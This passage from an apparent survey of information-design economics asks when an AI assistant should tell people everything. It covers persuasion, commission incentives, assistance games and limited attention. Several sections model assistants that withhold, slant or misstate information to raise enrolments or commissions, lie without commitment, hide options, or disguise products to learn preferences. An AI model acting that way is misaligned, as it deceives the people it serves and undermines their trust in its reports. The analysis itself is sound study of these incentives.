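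In one of their examples, an online marketplace tells a seller something about each customer, and the seller then sets a price. Customers value the product at 1, 2 or 3. High types, who are 40 percent of customers, mostly value it at 3, and low types mostly value it at 1. Under silence, the seller charges everyone 2. If the marketplace reveals each customer's type, the seller charges high types 3 and low types 1. The table gives the average surplus of each type. A customer's surplus is the product's value to them minus the price if they buy, and 0 if they don't.

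| Policy | High types | Low types | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.36 |
| Full disclosure | 0 | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| Low types and half of high types share a label | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.64 |

Average surplus is the same under silence and full disclosure, but disclosure triples the low types' surplus and eliminates the high types'. The third policy is better for both types than silence. It gives one label to all the low types and half of the high types, so a customer with that label has a 3/4 chance of being a low type, which is just high enough that the seller charges 1. The other high types pay 3.

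Doval and Smolin also found a test for whether disclosure can make every type strictly better off than silence. It can if and only if, for every possible weighting of the types, a planner who maximised the weighted sum of their payoffs would prefer to disclose something. The course example fails this test. A planner who puts all the weight on people the course would not suit gains nothing by disclosing, because these people already make the right choice under silence. Full disclosure leaves them as well off as silence does.

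In some settings, disclosure only moves welfare from some people to others. Suppose that half of a lender's applicants always repay and half never do, and that the lender approves each applicant with a probability equal to its estimate of the chance that they will repay. Under silence, every applicant has a one-half chance of getting a loan. Under full disclosure, those who repay always get one and the others never do. The average approval rate is one half under every disclosure policy.

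There is a limit to how far a policy can favour one type by misleading people about it, because among people of a given type, the average posterior probability of that type is never below the prior. This holds even for the assistant that wants people to enrol. People the course would suit raise their belief that it suits them from 0.3 to 0.5, and the others lower theirs to 3/7 × 0.5, or about 0.21, on average. Both groups' beliefs move towards the truth on average, although the number of right choices stays the same.

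### When the price depends on what the buyer learns

Full disclosure is the best policy for the person when the course's fee is fixed, as it has been so far. This changes if the seller sets the fee after finding out how much the assistant tells people. Roesler and Szentes (2017), in *Buyer-Optimal Learning and Monopoly Pricing*, study a buyer who is unsure of their valuation of a product and receives a signal about it. The seller knows how informative the signal is, but not what the buyer learned from it, and makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. Production costs nothing. In the paper's worked example, every valuation between 0 and 1 is equally likely.

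| What the buyer learns | Price | Chance of a sale | Buyer's payoff | Seller's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Everything | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| The signal that is best for the buyer | about 0.2 | 1 | about 0.3 | about 0.2 |

A buyer who learns nothing expects the product to be worth 0.5, and the seller charges that. A buyer who learns everything buys only if the product is worth more to them than the price. The seller's best price is again 0.5, so half of the possible sales are lost. Full disclosure gives the buyer more than silence does, but less than half of what the best signal would give them.

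The best signal leaves the buyer with an estimate of the product's value between about 0.2 and 0.87. It spreads these estimates so that any price increase within this range loses just enough buyers to leave the seller's earnings unchanged. At a price of 0.4, for example, only about half of buyers would still buy, so the seller would earn about 0.2, the same as from selling to everyone at the lowest price. In equilibrium the seller charges that lowest price, and the buyer always buys, including in the one case in five where the product is worth less to them than they pay. Because the buyer buys whatever the signal shows, it never improves their decision and helps them only by keeping the price down.

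This works only if the buyer learns nothing more afterwards. Once the seller has set a price of 0.2, the buyer would do better to ask the assistant for the full answer and avoid the bad purchases. A seller who expected this would go back to charging 0.5. An assistant that answers every follow-up question would find it hard to keep the buyer's knowledge vague in the way that leads to the lower price.

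Ichihashi and Smolin (2023), in *Buyer-Optimal Algorithmic Recommendations*, give the assistant more power. Their algorithm can take the price into account when recommending products, and the buyer can buy only products it recommends. If the seller's cost is known, the algorithm can withhold its recommendation at any price above that cost, and the buyer gets all the gains from trade. In Roesler and Szentes's example, where the cost is zero, the buyer's payoff would be 0.5. But trade stops altogether if the true cost is even slightly higher than the figure the algorithm uses.

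When the seller's cost is private, the best algorithm for the buyer rewards low prices. It holds back some expensive products that are worth more to the buyer than their price and recommends some cheap ones that are worth less. Individually, these choices look like mistakes or the work of an assistant that serves somebody else. Ichihashi and Smolin conclude that anyone assessing such an algorithm has to consider how sellers respond to it.

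Higher prices can also undo the benefits of an assistant that chooses well. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026) models an AI shopping agent that can give consumers access to more products and choose among them without distortion. Consumers' total surplus rises in some cases, but in others it falls because higher prices outweigh both advantages.

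## Objectives under which the assistant's best disclosure is also the person's best

If the course has a fixed fee and the person meets Blackwell's four conditions, telling the person everything is best for both them and an assistant with the same utility function. Few assistants will share their users' utility functions exactly, because the companies that build them have to earn money. It therefore matters how far the two functions can differ before the assistant starts to withhold information.

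The assistant's objective can differ quite a lot from the person's and still make full disclosure best for both. If, in every state, the assistant's favourite action is the one a fully informed person would choose, full disclosure gives the assistant its favourite action every time, so no other policy can do better. For example, suppose the assistant gets the person's payoff (1 for a right choice) plus a bonus of λ whenever they enrol. If λ is below 1, the assistant still prefers that people skip a course that does not suit them, so it discloses everything. If λ is above 1, it wants everyone to enrol and switches to the persuasive policy. With λ = 2, that policy gives it an average payoff of 0.7 + 2 × 0.6 = 1.9 per person, compared with 1.6 under full disclosure. Right choices fall abruptly from 100 in 100 to 70 as λ passes 1.

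### Choosing how much

Many choices are about how much of something to do, and in these an assistant can disagree with the person in every state and still tell them everything. Suppose the person has enrolled and is deciding how many hours a week to study. The state ω is the number of hours that would suit them, and their payoff from studying *a* hours is −(*a* − ω)². Their best choice is *m*, the mean of ω under their posterior.

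An assistant that wants them to study b hours more than suits them has the payoff −(a − ω − b)², which multiplies out to

−(a − ω)² + 2b(a − ω) − b².

The first term is the person's own payoff and the last is a constant. The middle term rewards the assistant when the person studies too much, but the assistant can't gain from it on average. After each message the person chooses the mean of ω given that message, so their errors average zero under any disclosure policy. The assistant therefore does best by disclosing everything, however large b is. The enrolment bonus was different because the disclosure policy can change the average number of enrolments, from 0 to 60 in 100.

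Now suppose that the assistant wants the person to study kω hours, a fixed multiple of what suits them. Its average payoff is

(2k − 1)E[m²] − k²E[ω²].

Only E[m²] depends on the policy. It is smallest under silence, when m always equals the prior mean, and largest under full disclosure, when m equals ω. The assistant therefore discloses everything if k is above 1/2 and nothing if k is below 1/2. At 1/2, every policy gives it the same expected payoff. The cut-off is 1/2 because a fully informed person studies one more hour for each extra hour that would suit them, while an uninformed person does not respond. The assistant would prefer them to study k more hours, and k is closer to 1 than to 0 when it is above 1/2.

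The table gives the assistant's average loss when 2 hours and 6 hours are equally likely to suit the person. The person's own average loss is 0 under full disclosure and 4 under silence.

| What the assistant wants | Loss under full disclosure | Loss under silence |
|---|---|---|
| 3 hours more than suits them | 9 | 13 |
| Three times what suits them | 80 | 100 |
| Half of what suits them | 5 | 5 |
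| A quarter of what suits them | 11.25 | 9.25 |
| 5 hours, whatever suits them | 5 | 1 |

The assistant that always wants 5 hours is often closer to the person's ideal than the one that wants three times that ideal, but it stays silent. Whether an assistant discloses depends on whether the number of hours it wants changes with the person's situation.

Kamenica and Gentzkow use these payoffs to study a lobbying group that commissions research to influence a well-meaning politician. The politician wants the socially best policy, ω. The group's ideal policy is αω + (1 − α)ω*, where ω* is a fixed policy more extreme than any the politician would choose. The group commissions a fully revealing study if α is above 1/2 and no study if α is below 1/2. The value of ω* does not affect this choice, because the expected loss it causes is the same whichever study the group commissions. This result does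 not fit the fact that industry-funded studies often seem to favour the industry. Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest that the audience may not be fully rational, that the lobby may be unable to commit to honest reporting, or that real payoffs may have a different form.

Commitment is particularly important for an assistant with a constant bias. If its objective favors three hours more than would suit the person, and it has already seen that two hours would suit them, it has an incentive to tell them five.

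### A test on the two utility functions

The calculation for study hours was easy because both payoffs are quadratic. *On the Optimality of Full Disclosure* (Catonini and Stepanov, 2023) gives a condition that covers many other payoffs. The person has utility U and picks an action on a scale, such as a number of hours. In each state, U is strictly concave in the action and peaks within the scale. The assistant's utility V can depend on the action and the state in almost any way.

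The argument starts with a message that does not distinguish between two states, so the person chooses an action between the ones that would be right for each. If the assistant reveals the state instead, the person chooses a higher action in one state and a lower action in the other. The assistant does at least as well by revealing the state if its expected gain from the higher action is at least as large as its expected loss from the lower one.

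The two moves may have different lengths, so Catonini and Stepanov compare them using the person's marginal utility, U_a, which is the person's gain from a slightly higher action. At the compromise action, the marginal utilities in the two states, weighted by their probabilities, are equal and opposite. Each shrinks to zero as the person moves to the right action for that state. The assistant's gain from a slightly higher action is V_a, and −U_aa is the rate at which the person's marginal utility falls as the action rises. The ratio V_a/(−U_aa) is therefore the assistant's gain from raising the action enough to lower the person's marginal utility by one unit.

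Full disclosure is optimal if this ratio never falls when the action rises and the person's marginal utility goes from negative to positive. This means that the assistant values a higher action at least as much when the person wants a higher action as when the person wants a lower one. Catonini and Stepanov describe this condition as a minimal alignment of interests. It always holds when V equals U.

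For the assistant that wants b extra hours, the ratio is ω − a + b. The person's marginal utility is 2(ω − a), so ω − a rises when marginal utility goes from negative to positive, and the ratio rises with it. The constant b cancels out of the comparison, so the condition holds for any b.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so an assistant that fails it may still have no reason to hide anything. For the assistant that wants kω hours, the ratio is kω − a, and the condition holds only if k is at least 1. For k between 1/2 and 1 it fails, although full disclosure is still optimal. Catonini and Stepanov also give a test that shows when full disclosure is not optimal, but here it does so only when k is 0 or less.

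The condition is more useful when payoffs depend on more than the posterior mean. In one of their examples, a worker gets a share of what they produce but does not know how productive their effort will be. The employer knows, and both would like productivity to be high. If the employer is risk-neutral and the worker is only mildly risk-averse, the employer does best to reveal everything. If the worker is very risk-averse, good news makes them work less, because they reach a comfortable income with less effort. Full disclosure then stops being optimal, because the worker cuts back just when the employer gains most from effort. If the employer is at least as risk-averse as such a worker, full disclosure is optimal again, even though it lowers average effort. Both sides therefore have to want a higher action in roughly the same circumstances, as well as like the same states.

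### Two states at a time

*Persuasion and Matching* (Kolotilin, Corrao and Wolitzky, 2023) gives an exact test for a narrower class of problems, in which the person has a single best action at any belief and wants a higher action in higher states, while the assistant always wants a higher action. Full disclosure is then optimal for the assistant if and only if, for every pair of states and any probabilities the person might assign to them, the assistant would rather reveal which state is true than leave the person unsure.

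Checking pairs is enough because these problems always have an optimal policy in which each message leaves at most two states possible. If no pair is worth mixing, no such policy can beat full disclosure. If some pair is worth mixing, the assistant can improve on full disclosure by mixing those two states and revealing all the others.

The test gives a simple rule for commissions. Suppose a course's fit with the person's taste is a number x between 0 and 1, and the person enrols if the fit they expect is above the value of their next-best option. Only they know that value, which to the assistant is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, so the chance that they enrol equals the expected fit. The assistant earns a commission w(x) if they enrol in a course with fit x. For two fits x₁ and x₂, with probabilities ρ and 1 − ρ, revealing the fit instead of mixing the two changes the assistant's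 average earnings by

ρ(1 − ρ)(w₂ − w₁)(x₂ − x₁).

Full disclosure is therefore optimal if and only if the commission never falls as the fit improves. Suppose that fits of 0.2 and 0.8 are equally likely. If the commission is 1 for the worse fit and 3 for the better one, the assistant earns 1.3 on average by revealing the fit and 1.0 by hiding it. If the commissions are reversed, it earns 0.7 by revealing the fit and 1.0 by hiding it. Rayo and Segal's advertising platform has the same incentive to hide information when its more profitable adverts are less relevant.

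### Three rewards for the course assistant

We can also use the shape of the assistant's payoff, as a function of the person's belief, to see what simple rewards would do in the original course example. The three rewards below are illustrations, and no company is known to use exactly these.

| What the assistant gets | Shape | Best policy for the assistant | Right choices in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
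| The person's own payoff | V-shaped | Full disclosure | 100 |
| 1 for each enrolment | Step | Partial disclosure | 70 |
| A penalty for changing the person's mind | Single peak at the prior | Silence | 70 |

The third reward could describe an assistant that people rate highly when it leaves their view of themselves unchanged. The person starts with a belief of 0.3, and any useful evidence would change it, so the assistant shows them none. Its reward doesn't depend on whether they enrol, but they make the right choice only as often as they would with an assistant rewarded solely for enrolment.

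A mixture of rewards is more realistic. Suppose the assistant gets the person's payoff minus c times the square of the change in their belief. It discloses everything if c is at most 1, nothing if c is at least 2.5, and weak evidence in between. When c = 2, for example, 90 people in 100 end with a belief of 0.25 and 10 with a belief of 0.75, and 75 of the 100 choose correctly. In this example, a small penalty for changing beliefs therefore does no harm, but a larger one removes most of the benefit of having an assistant. Rewards for engagement raise different questions because they depend on how the assistant spreads its evidence over time.

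### When closer preferences reduce disclosure

Kamenica and Gentzkow found that when the preferences of a sender (here, the assistant) and a receiver (the person) become more aligned, the sender's optimal policy can become either more or less informative. By their definition, preferences become more aligned when the receiver responds to each belief more as the sender would like. This never makes the sender worse off. A receiver who responds to evidence as the sender wants gives the sender more reason to provide evidence, but also needs less of it before doing what the sender wants.

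The course example illustrates the second effect. Suppose the assistant wants the person to enrol, and the person becomes keener to enrol because they now mind missing a good course more than taking a bad one. The probability they must assign to the course being good before they enrol then falls below one half.

| Belief the person needs | Enrol, in 100 | Of these, the course does not suit |
|---|---|---|
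| 0.9 | 33 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 60 | 30 |
| 0.4 | 75 | 45 |
| 0.3 | 100 | 70 |

The assistant gives better evidence to a sceptical person than to an eager one. It gives an almost fully accurate answer to the person who needs a belief of 0.9 and tells the person who needs only 0.3 nothing.

The effect is more predictable when the assistant's preferences change instead of the person's. Curello and Sinander (2022), in *The comparative statics of persuasion*, study problems in which the sender's payoff depends only on the mean of the posterior. They prove that adding a fixed multiple of the receiver's expected payoff to the sender's own never leads the sender to choose a strictly less informative policy. With two states, the new policy is at least as informative as the old one. With more states, this stronger conclusion requires a further condition on the shape of the sender's payoff, which S-shaped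 payoffs, for example, satisfy.

A different kind of concern for the receiver can reduce disclosure. Curello and Sinander point out that a sender may care more about improving poor prospects than good ones, which makes its concern a concave function of the receiver's expected payoff. Take the person who buys a share of the lectures equal to their belief p that the course will suit them. This is their best choice if a share a is worth 2a to them when the course suits, nothing when it does not, and costs a² either way. Their expected payoff after a message is then p². An assistant whose commission equals the share earns 0.3 on average under every policy. If it also values the person's expected payoff, it discloses everything. But if it instead values the fourth root of that payoff, which is √p, it discloses nothing. Full disclosure would leave 70 people in 100 with an expected payoff of zero,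 and this assistant prefers to leave everyone with a small positive one. This makes the person worse off on average, because their payoff is 0.09 under silence and 0.3 under full disclosure.

Closer preferences can also make less disclosure optimal when the person has to learn something from somebody else. In Kishishita and Tsujita (2026), *Feedback Design in the Shadow of Strategic Communication*, a firm decides how much to reveal about an employee's potential. The employee then describes a project to a manager, without proof, and the manager decides how ambitious the project should be. Employees with more potential want more ambitious projects than the manager does, so a high assessment widens the disagreement and makes the employee's account less credible. Full disclosure is optimal if the conflict is small, because the employee's account stays informative, and also if it is large, because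 the account is already uninformative. If the conflict is moderate, the firm may do better to withhold some of the assessment, even if it wants exactly what the manager wants.

*Designing AI-Mediated Communication in Teams* (2026) has a similar result, in which an AI informs workers about a shared state before they report their own preferences. The AI may do best to blur the state, even when the workers' targets are aligned, because some workers would stop disclosing their preferences if they knew the state exactly. Evidence can also become useless to a person when an opponent sees it. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) describes two players searching for treasure in one of two places. Telling one player where it is raises that player's average winnings from 1/2 to 3/4, but telling both leaves each with 1/2. This model has no commitment,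 but it differs from the course example mainly because another player acts on the same information.

### Assistants that share the person's goal and still hide things

An *assistance game* is a model in which a human and an AI assistant share a reward function that only the human knows. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) examines whether an assistant that wants exactly what the human wants would ever need to interfere with what the human sees, when both the human and the assistant see only part of what is happening. An action counts as interference if another action available to the assistant would have had the same effects on the world and on immediate rewards but given the human strictly more information, in Blackwell's sense.

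If the assistant has no private information, meaning that the human's observations always reveal what the assistant observed, there is an optimal pair of strategies without interference. Otherwise, every optimal pair may require interference. In one example, a human asks for a list of ten versions of a software package and picks one to install. The assistant knows which versions are compatible with the rest of the system, but it can only remove entries from the list. Its best strategy is to remove the incompatible versions, and the human can then choose from the list without knowing that anything is missing.

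This is consistent with the rule that information cannot hurt if one considers the assistant's whole strategy. Someone who knows that the assistant removes only incompatible versions learns more from the short list than from the full one. Emmons and colleagues prove that every assistance game of this kind has an optimal pair of strategies with no interference in this broader sense. They also prove that the assistant need not remove anything if it can communicate with the person without limit. They still expect the problem to matter in practice, because reading messages takes time and people sometimes misunderstand them.

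When a human does not play optimally, the assistant can have two further reasons to interfere. The first is to find out what the human wants. Suppose a human is choosing between two computers of the same type, while the assistant needs to know which of two types they prefer for a later job. If the human simply picks the better computer, the assistant learns nothing about which type they prefer. It can find out by making one of the computers look like the other type. This is interference even under the broader definition. Letting the assistant send messages does not remove the need for it, but two-way communication does, because the human can then state their preference. This remedy requires the human to know their own preferences, as they do throughout these games. Someone still discovering whether they like statistics could not tell the assistant.

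The second reason is that people make mistakes. Emmons and colleagues use *Boltzmann rationality*, a common model in which the human usually chooses the better option but errs more when the options are close in value. In their example, one of two settings for a command is worth 0 and the other is worth 1 or 7, with equal probability. A long manual shows which setting is better and by how much, while a short summary shows only which is better. After reading the summary, the human compares an expected 4 with 0 and rarely errs. After reading the manual, they sometimes compare 1 with 0 and often choose wrongly. With the rationality parameter set to 1, the human averages about 3.93 with the summary and 3.86 with the manual. For any positive, finite value of the parameter, there is a game in which every optimal assistant interferes, even though neither side has private information.

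Emmons and colleagues also simulated a choice among five products to see how much hiding is worthwhile. Each product's value is the sum of two attributes. The human sees one attribute of every product. The assistant sees the other attribute of some products and can hide products from the human. When the human chose almost at random, the best assistant hid all but one product, in effect making the choice itself. When the human was more rational, hiding too many products did more harm than good because it wasted what the human could see. An assistant with no private observations did worse with every extra product it hid.

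## Filtering information for a person with limited attention

The earlier sections mostly describe a person who takes in whatever the assistant shows them. In practice, they may ask about the statistics course, get four screens of text and read half a screen. An assistant whose only goal is to help them choose well may then have a reason to cut the text. Whether cutting helps depends on what they would have skipped anyway, and on whether saving them reading time counts as a benefit.

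### What is worth reading

In models of *rational inattention*, which grew out of papers by Christopher Sims in 1998 and 2003, the person decides how closely to attend to the assistant's policy after the assistant has chosen it. They can choose any garbling of the policy, from the whole message down to nothing, and they pick the one that maximises their expected payoff from the decision minus a penalty for the effort of processing.

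The usual attention cost is a positive constant multiplied by the expected reduction in *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty. With two states, a belief p has entropy of −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits, which is 1 at p = 0.5 and 0 when the person is certain. Entropy is strictly concave, so posteriors that average to the prior have less entropy, on average, than the prior has. Learning therefore always has a positive cost on this measure, as lecture slides from Columbia University explain.

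The person who puts the chance that the course would suit them at 0.3 has 0.88 bits of uncertainty. Suppose the effort of processing one bit offsets a 0.5 increase in their chance of choosing rightly. Taking in a full answer would then require effort equivalent to 0.44 and raise that chance by only 0.3, so they don't do it. They do best to skim, reading until the odds are 4 to 1 one way or the other. Their estimate that the course would suit them ends up at 0.8 one time in six and at 0.2 otherwise. They then choose rightly 80% of the time, and after subtracting the effort they are slightly better off than if they had read nothing (0.72 against 0.70).

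Giving this person less to read does not help. If the assistant replaces the full answer with the students' accounts from the first section (favourable with probability 0.8 or 0.2), the person skims those too and chooses correctly only about 75% of the time.

### One issue or several

In *Attention Management*, Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei (2020) asked when a well-meaning principal should withhold information from someone with limited attention. Their principal cares about the quality of the decision but not the effort of processing the information, like a teacher who wants a student to do well in an exam and doesn't mind how tiring the revision is. They proved that full disclosure is best for such a principal in every decision problem if and only if the environment has a single issue.

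An *issue* here is a dimension of information. With two states, a belief is a single number, so there is only one issue, and evidence can only separate one state from the other. The person cannot learn about the wrong thing, though they may learn too little. With three states there are two dimensions, and the person has to choose which to spend effort on. Chen and colleagues' model of AI advice had the same difference between two states and three.

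For an example with three states, suppose the person has settled on statistics and is choosing how theoretical a course to take, on a scale from −1 (purely applied) to 1 (purely theoretical). Their ideal course is equally likely to be at −1, 0 or 1, and their loss is the square of the distance between it and the one they choose. The two issues are which way their taste leans and whether it leans at all.

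These are the payoffs in *Optimal Attention Management* (Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei, 2020), where the states are the answers true, false and uncertain to an exam question. The cost of attention in that model is κ times the expected squared distance between posterior and prior, with each belief treated as a list of three probabilities. This makes it easy to tell which policies get the person's full attention. Put the messages in order of the actions they lead to. If the policy has no redundant messages, the person attends to all of it if and only if, for each pair of neighbouring messages,

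(difference in action) ≥ √κ × (distance between beliefs).

Under full disclosure, any two of the three beliefs are √2 apart. The applied and theoretical ends lead to actions 2 apart, so telling them apart is worth the effort if κ is at most 2. The mixture leads to an action 1 away from the action at either end, so telling it apart from them is worth the effort only if κ is at most 1/2.

When κ is 0.8, a person who is offered everything works out which end they can rule out and stops there. The other end then has a 2/3 chance of suiting them and the mixture has a 1/3 chance, so they choose 2/3 or −2/3, and their average loss is 0.22. The assistant can reduce this loss by telling 21 percent of the people whose taste leans toward one end that a mixture would suit them. Those who hear "applied" or "theoretical" can be certain it is true. Those who hear "mixture" know the assistant's rule, so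 they put the chance that a mixture suits them at 71 percent. If people attend to all three messages, their average loss falls to 0.14.

They do attend, for two reasons. The belief that goes with "mixture" is now closer to the other two, while the actions are still 1 apart, so the distinction takes less effort for the same benefit. Their old shortcut of attending only to the direction of their taste is also less useful, because some of the evidence about direction is now labelled "mixture" and the shortcut can get them no further than 0.53 or −0.53. At 21 percent, the shortcut and full attention are equally good for them, and by assumption they then do what the principal prefers.

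### From downplaying to exaggerating

Lipnowski and colleagues say that a principal *downplays* the state by reporting 0 in some cases where the truth is at one end, and *exaggerates* it by reporting an end when the truth is 0. They worked out the best policy for every prior and κ. When the three states are equally likely, the best policy changes with κ as follows.

| κ | Best policy for a principal that ignores effort |
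|---|---|
| Up to 1/2 | Full disclosure |
| 1/2 to 6/7 | Downplay, more often as κ rises |
| 6/7 to 3/2 | Exaggerate, always reporting 0 as the same end |
| 3/2 to 2 | Exaggerate, dividing the 0 cases between the two ends |
| Above 2 | Irrelevant, as the person attends to nothing |

When κ is 1.2, for example, the assistant tells the person only whether a purely theoretical course would suit them, which leaves a single issue to consider. People who hear "yes" choose 1, and the rest choose −1/2.

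Downplaying leaves most people with exactly the right course and a few with one that is a full step away. As κ rises, the assistant has to hide more of the one-sided cases to keep the person's attention, so these large mistakes become more common. With exaggeration at κ = 1.2, two thirds of people make a mistake, but only of half a step. Because losses are squared, a full-step mistake counts four times as much as a half-step one. At κ = 6/7 the average loss is 1/6 under both policies, and above that the best policy switches abruptly from downplaying to exaggeration.

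### Plain advice for clear cases, detail for close ones

In *Persuading a Rationally Inattentive Agent*, Bloedel and Segal (2021) model a receiver who spends effort working out which message the sender sent, rather than learning about the state directly. The receiver decides whether to act, and the state s is what the receiver gains by acting, so s is negative when acting would be a mistake.

If the two sides want the same decision and the sender ignores the effort of paying attention, the best policy withholds detail about extreme values of s. Bloedel's *Designing Disclosure for an Inattentive Audience* describes this policy as giving a definitive recommendation when the right action is clear-cut and full information otherwise. The arithmetic supports it, although it seems odd to give the least detail when the most is at stake.

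Suppose s is equally likely to be −8, −4, 4 or 8, and processing each bit lowers the person's payoff by 1. Because good and bad prospects are evenly balanced, the person responds correctly to a message worth x with odds of 2ˣ to 1. If the assistant reports s exactly, they err one time in 17 when 4 is at stake and one time in 257 when 8 is at stake, so the average loss from mistakes is 0.133. If it says only "yes" or "no", each message is worth 6 on average, they err one time in 65, and the average loss falls to 0.092.

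The recommendation works because the person can't tell a medium-stakes "yes" from a high-stakes one and has to treat both with some care. Mistakes when the stakes are 4 fall from 5.9 to 1.5 percent, which more than makes up for a rise from 0.4 to 1.5 percent when they are 8. The total information the person processes rises from 0.82 to 0.89 bits. Including close calls in the recommendation would remove this advantage. If the values are 2 and 4 on either side of zero, the average loss is 0.32 with exact reports and 0.33 with plain recommendations, because a "yes" that may be worth only 2 is less worth attending to.

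This policy needs commitment even though both sides want the same decision. An assistant that gives no weight to the person's effort always wants a little more attention than it gets, so it has an incentive to overstate the stakes. In slides for *Persuasion with Rational Inattention*, an earlier version of their paper, Bloedel and Segal (2019) report that a sender without commitment can convey at most whether s is positive or negative.

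Limited attention also changes the problem for an assistant that wants enrolments. Its persuasive policy gave the person the same payoff as silence, so they will not read its messages if reading takes any effort. The messages must therefore be worth reading, in addition to meeting the obedience condition that the person would follow the recommendation once they read it. With two states, the sender in Bloedel and Segal's slides has to provide more information than it would if attention took no effort.

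With more states, a sender whose interests conflict with the receiver's may distract the receiver with detail. It describes at length the states in which the two disagree, and the receiver makes more mistakes in those states. In *Strategic Obfuscation* (Linhares and Monte, 2025), a firm also chooses how hard its information is to process, through devices such as fine print. It may let consumers learn a little, because this sustains sales while still producing mistakes. The length of an assistant's answers is therefore a poor guide to its motives, since a well-meaning assistant may give short answers to the clearest questions and a self-interested one may give long answers.

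### Whose effort counts

In these models, the case for filtering holds only if we ignore the person's effort. A disclosure policy acts as a menu of garblings, or less informative versions of what is disclosed, and full disclosure offers every garbling. The person chooses from the menu by their own objective, which includes effort, so a longer menu cannot make them worse off. The same is true under Bloedel and Segal's measure of effort, because filtering messages never reduces the effort needed to learn a given amount about the state.

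The table adds the cost of attention to the average loss in the example of the three courses. Someone who attends to nothing has a total of 0.67.

| κ | Loss, everything offered | Loss, best filter | Loss plus effort, everything offered | Loss plus effort, best filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 1.2 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| 1.8 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.62 | 0.67 |

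At κ = 0.8, the filter reduces the average loss by 0.08 but doubles the effort, from 0.18 to 0.36. At κ = 1.8, it eliminates everything the person could have gained from the assistant. Downplaying at κ = 0.8 is better than showing everything only if the assistant gives the person's effort less than about 46 percent of the weight the person gives it.

A teacher or doctor might reasonably ignore the effort a person spends on reading, especially if a bad decision would harm somebody else. Ignoring it is harder to defend when an adult is choosing an evening course, because the same person does the reading and lives with the choice. One possible defence is that people give the effort too much weight because it comes first (present bias).

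Another result in Bloedel and Segal's slides supports the same conclusion. If the person has a fixed capacity for information and using it takes no effort, full disclosure is always best, even for a sender that ignores effort. The person already uses the whole capacity for whatever most improves the decision, which is also what the sender wants. So people's limited capacity, the most familiar reason for shortening an answer, does not justify doing so here. The filters above work only by getting people to try harder than they would have chosen to.

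An important exception arises when ignoring irrelevant information takes effort. *Inattentive Economies* (Angeletos and Sastry, 2019) finds that the standard efficiency results still hold in markets with inattentive participants if they can disregard irrelevant aspects of the world without effort. The entropy-based cost has this property, but other costs may not. If the one useful line is on the third screen and the person has to read the first two to find it, cutting those two screens saves effort and may improve the decision. This is probably the most common reason for wanting a short answer, and an assistant can act on it without overriding anyone's view of what their time is worth.

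### What the assistant has to know about the person

A filter based on how much effort attention takes a person, κ, can do harm if the assistant misjudges that effort. Reporting 21 percent of one-sided tastes as a mixture is best when κ is 0.8. If κ is actually 0.4, the person would have attended to everything and chosen perfectly without the filter, which causes them a loss of 0.14. If κ is even slightly above 0.8, they stop attending to the "mixture" message and fall back on the shortcut, which the filter has made worse. Their average loss is then 0.39, compared with 0.22 if the assistant had shown them everything. When the best filter downplays, it always leaves the person barely willing to attend fully, so underestimating κ even slightly does a lot of harm. A cautious assistant would downplay a little more than the formula suggests.

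The model also needs the right kind of information cost. Hébert and Woodford (2020), in *Neighborhood-Based Information Costs*, argue that the entropy-based cost poorly predicts behaviour in perceptual experiments, and propose costs that reflect how close two states are. This would matter for the three courses, because the mixed course is easier to confuse with either of the other two than those two are with each other.

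*Persuading an inattentive and privately informed receiver* (Dall'Ara, 2024) casts some doubt on the value of asking people how much they mind reading and tailoring the evidence to their answers. In its model, the sender wants the receiver to act whatever the state, and the receiver exerts effort to raise the chance of seeing the signal. The sender could offer a menu, with a different signal for each thing the receiver might report about herself. But for any such menu that induces honest reports, there is a single signal that leads to the same actions and the same effort when offered to everybody. This also holds when receivers' cost of attention is private. The result does not extend automatically to a well-meaning assistant with three states to describe, but it suggests that a good general policy may lose less than one would expect.

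### Choosing which facts to show

Readers cannot pick out exactly the parts worth reading without first reading the rest, although models of rational inattention assume they can. An assistant that has already read everything can do some of this selection for them. Guo and Spiess study an algorithm that helps in this way. It sees every feature of a case and shows the person at most k of them.

What the assistant should show depends a lot on whether the person considers why they are seeing these facts, which the naive reader in the first section does not do. Suppose a course has either 0 or 1 hours of seminars a week and either 0 or 9 hours of homework, with all four combinations equally likely. The person wants to estimate both numbers, but the assistant can show only one. It could show the seminar hours if the total is odd and the homework hours if it is even. A person who knows this rule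 can work out both numbers from the one they see. A person who doesn't consider why they were shown that number has to guess the homework hours half the time, and their squared error across both numbers averages 10.25. It would average 0.25 if the assistant always showed the homework hours.

A rule that works perfectly for one reader can therefore work very badly for another. Guo and Spiess also proved that finding the best rule for the first kind of reader is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem whose solutions are easy to check, even when every feature is yes-or-no and the algorithm shows only one. For readers who take facts at face value, the algorithm can try every set of up to k features, which is manageable when k is small.

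They tested several rules on survey data for 1,521 homes around Minneapolis. A simulated reader saw some of 43 facts about each home, took them at face value, and estimated the other facts and the home's value. The table gives the average error, scaled so that the error is 1 when the reader sees no facts.

| Facts shown | Same facts for every home | Facts chosen for each home |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.39 |
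| 3 | 0.58 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.39 | 0.16 |
| All 43 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

Ten well-chosen facts led to better estimates than all 43. An algorithm that stopped when the next fact would increase the error did better still, with a score of 0.13 and typically 25 facts per home. Guo and Spiess explain that weakly related facts add noise to the reader's estimate of the home's value. But the algorithm also had an advantage that few real assistants would have, because it knew each home's recorded value and used it to choose facts by how much they reduced the actual error. It could not show the reader that value, but it could pull the estimate towards it by picking the right true facts. An assistant with other aims could use the same method to pull the estimate somewhere else.

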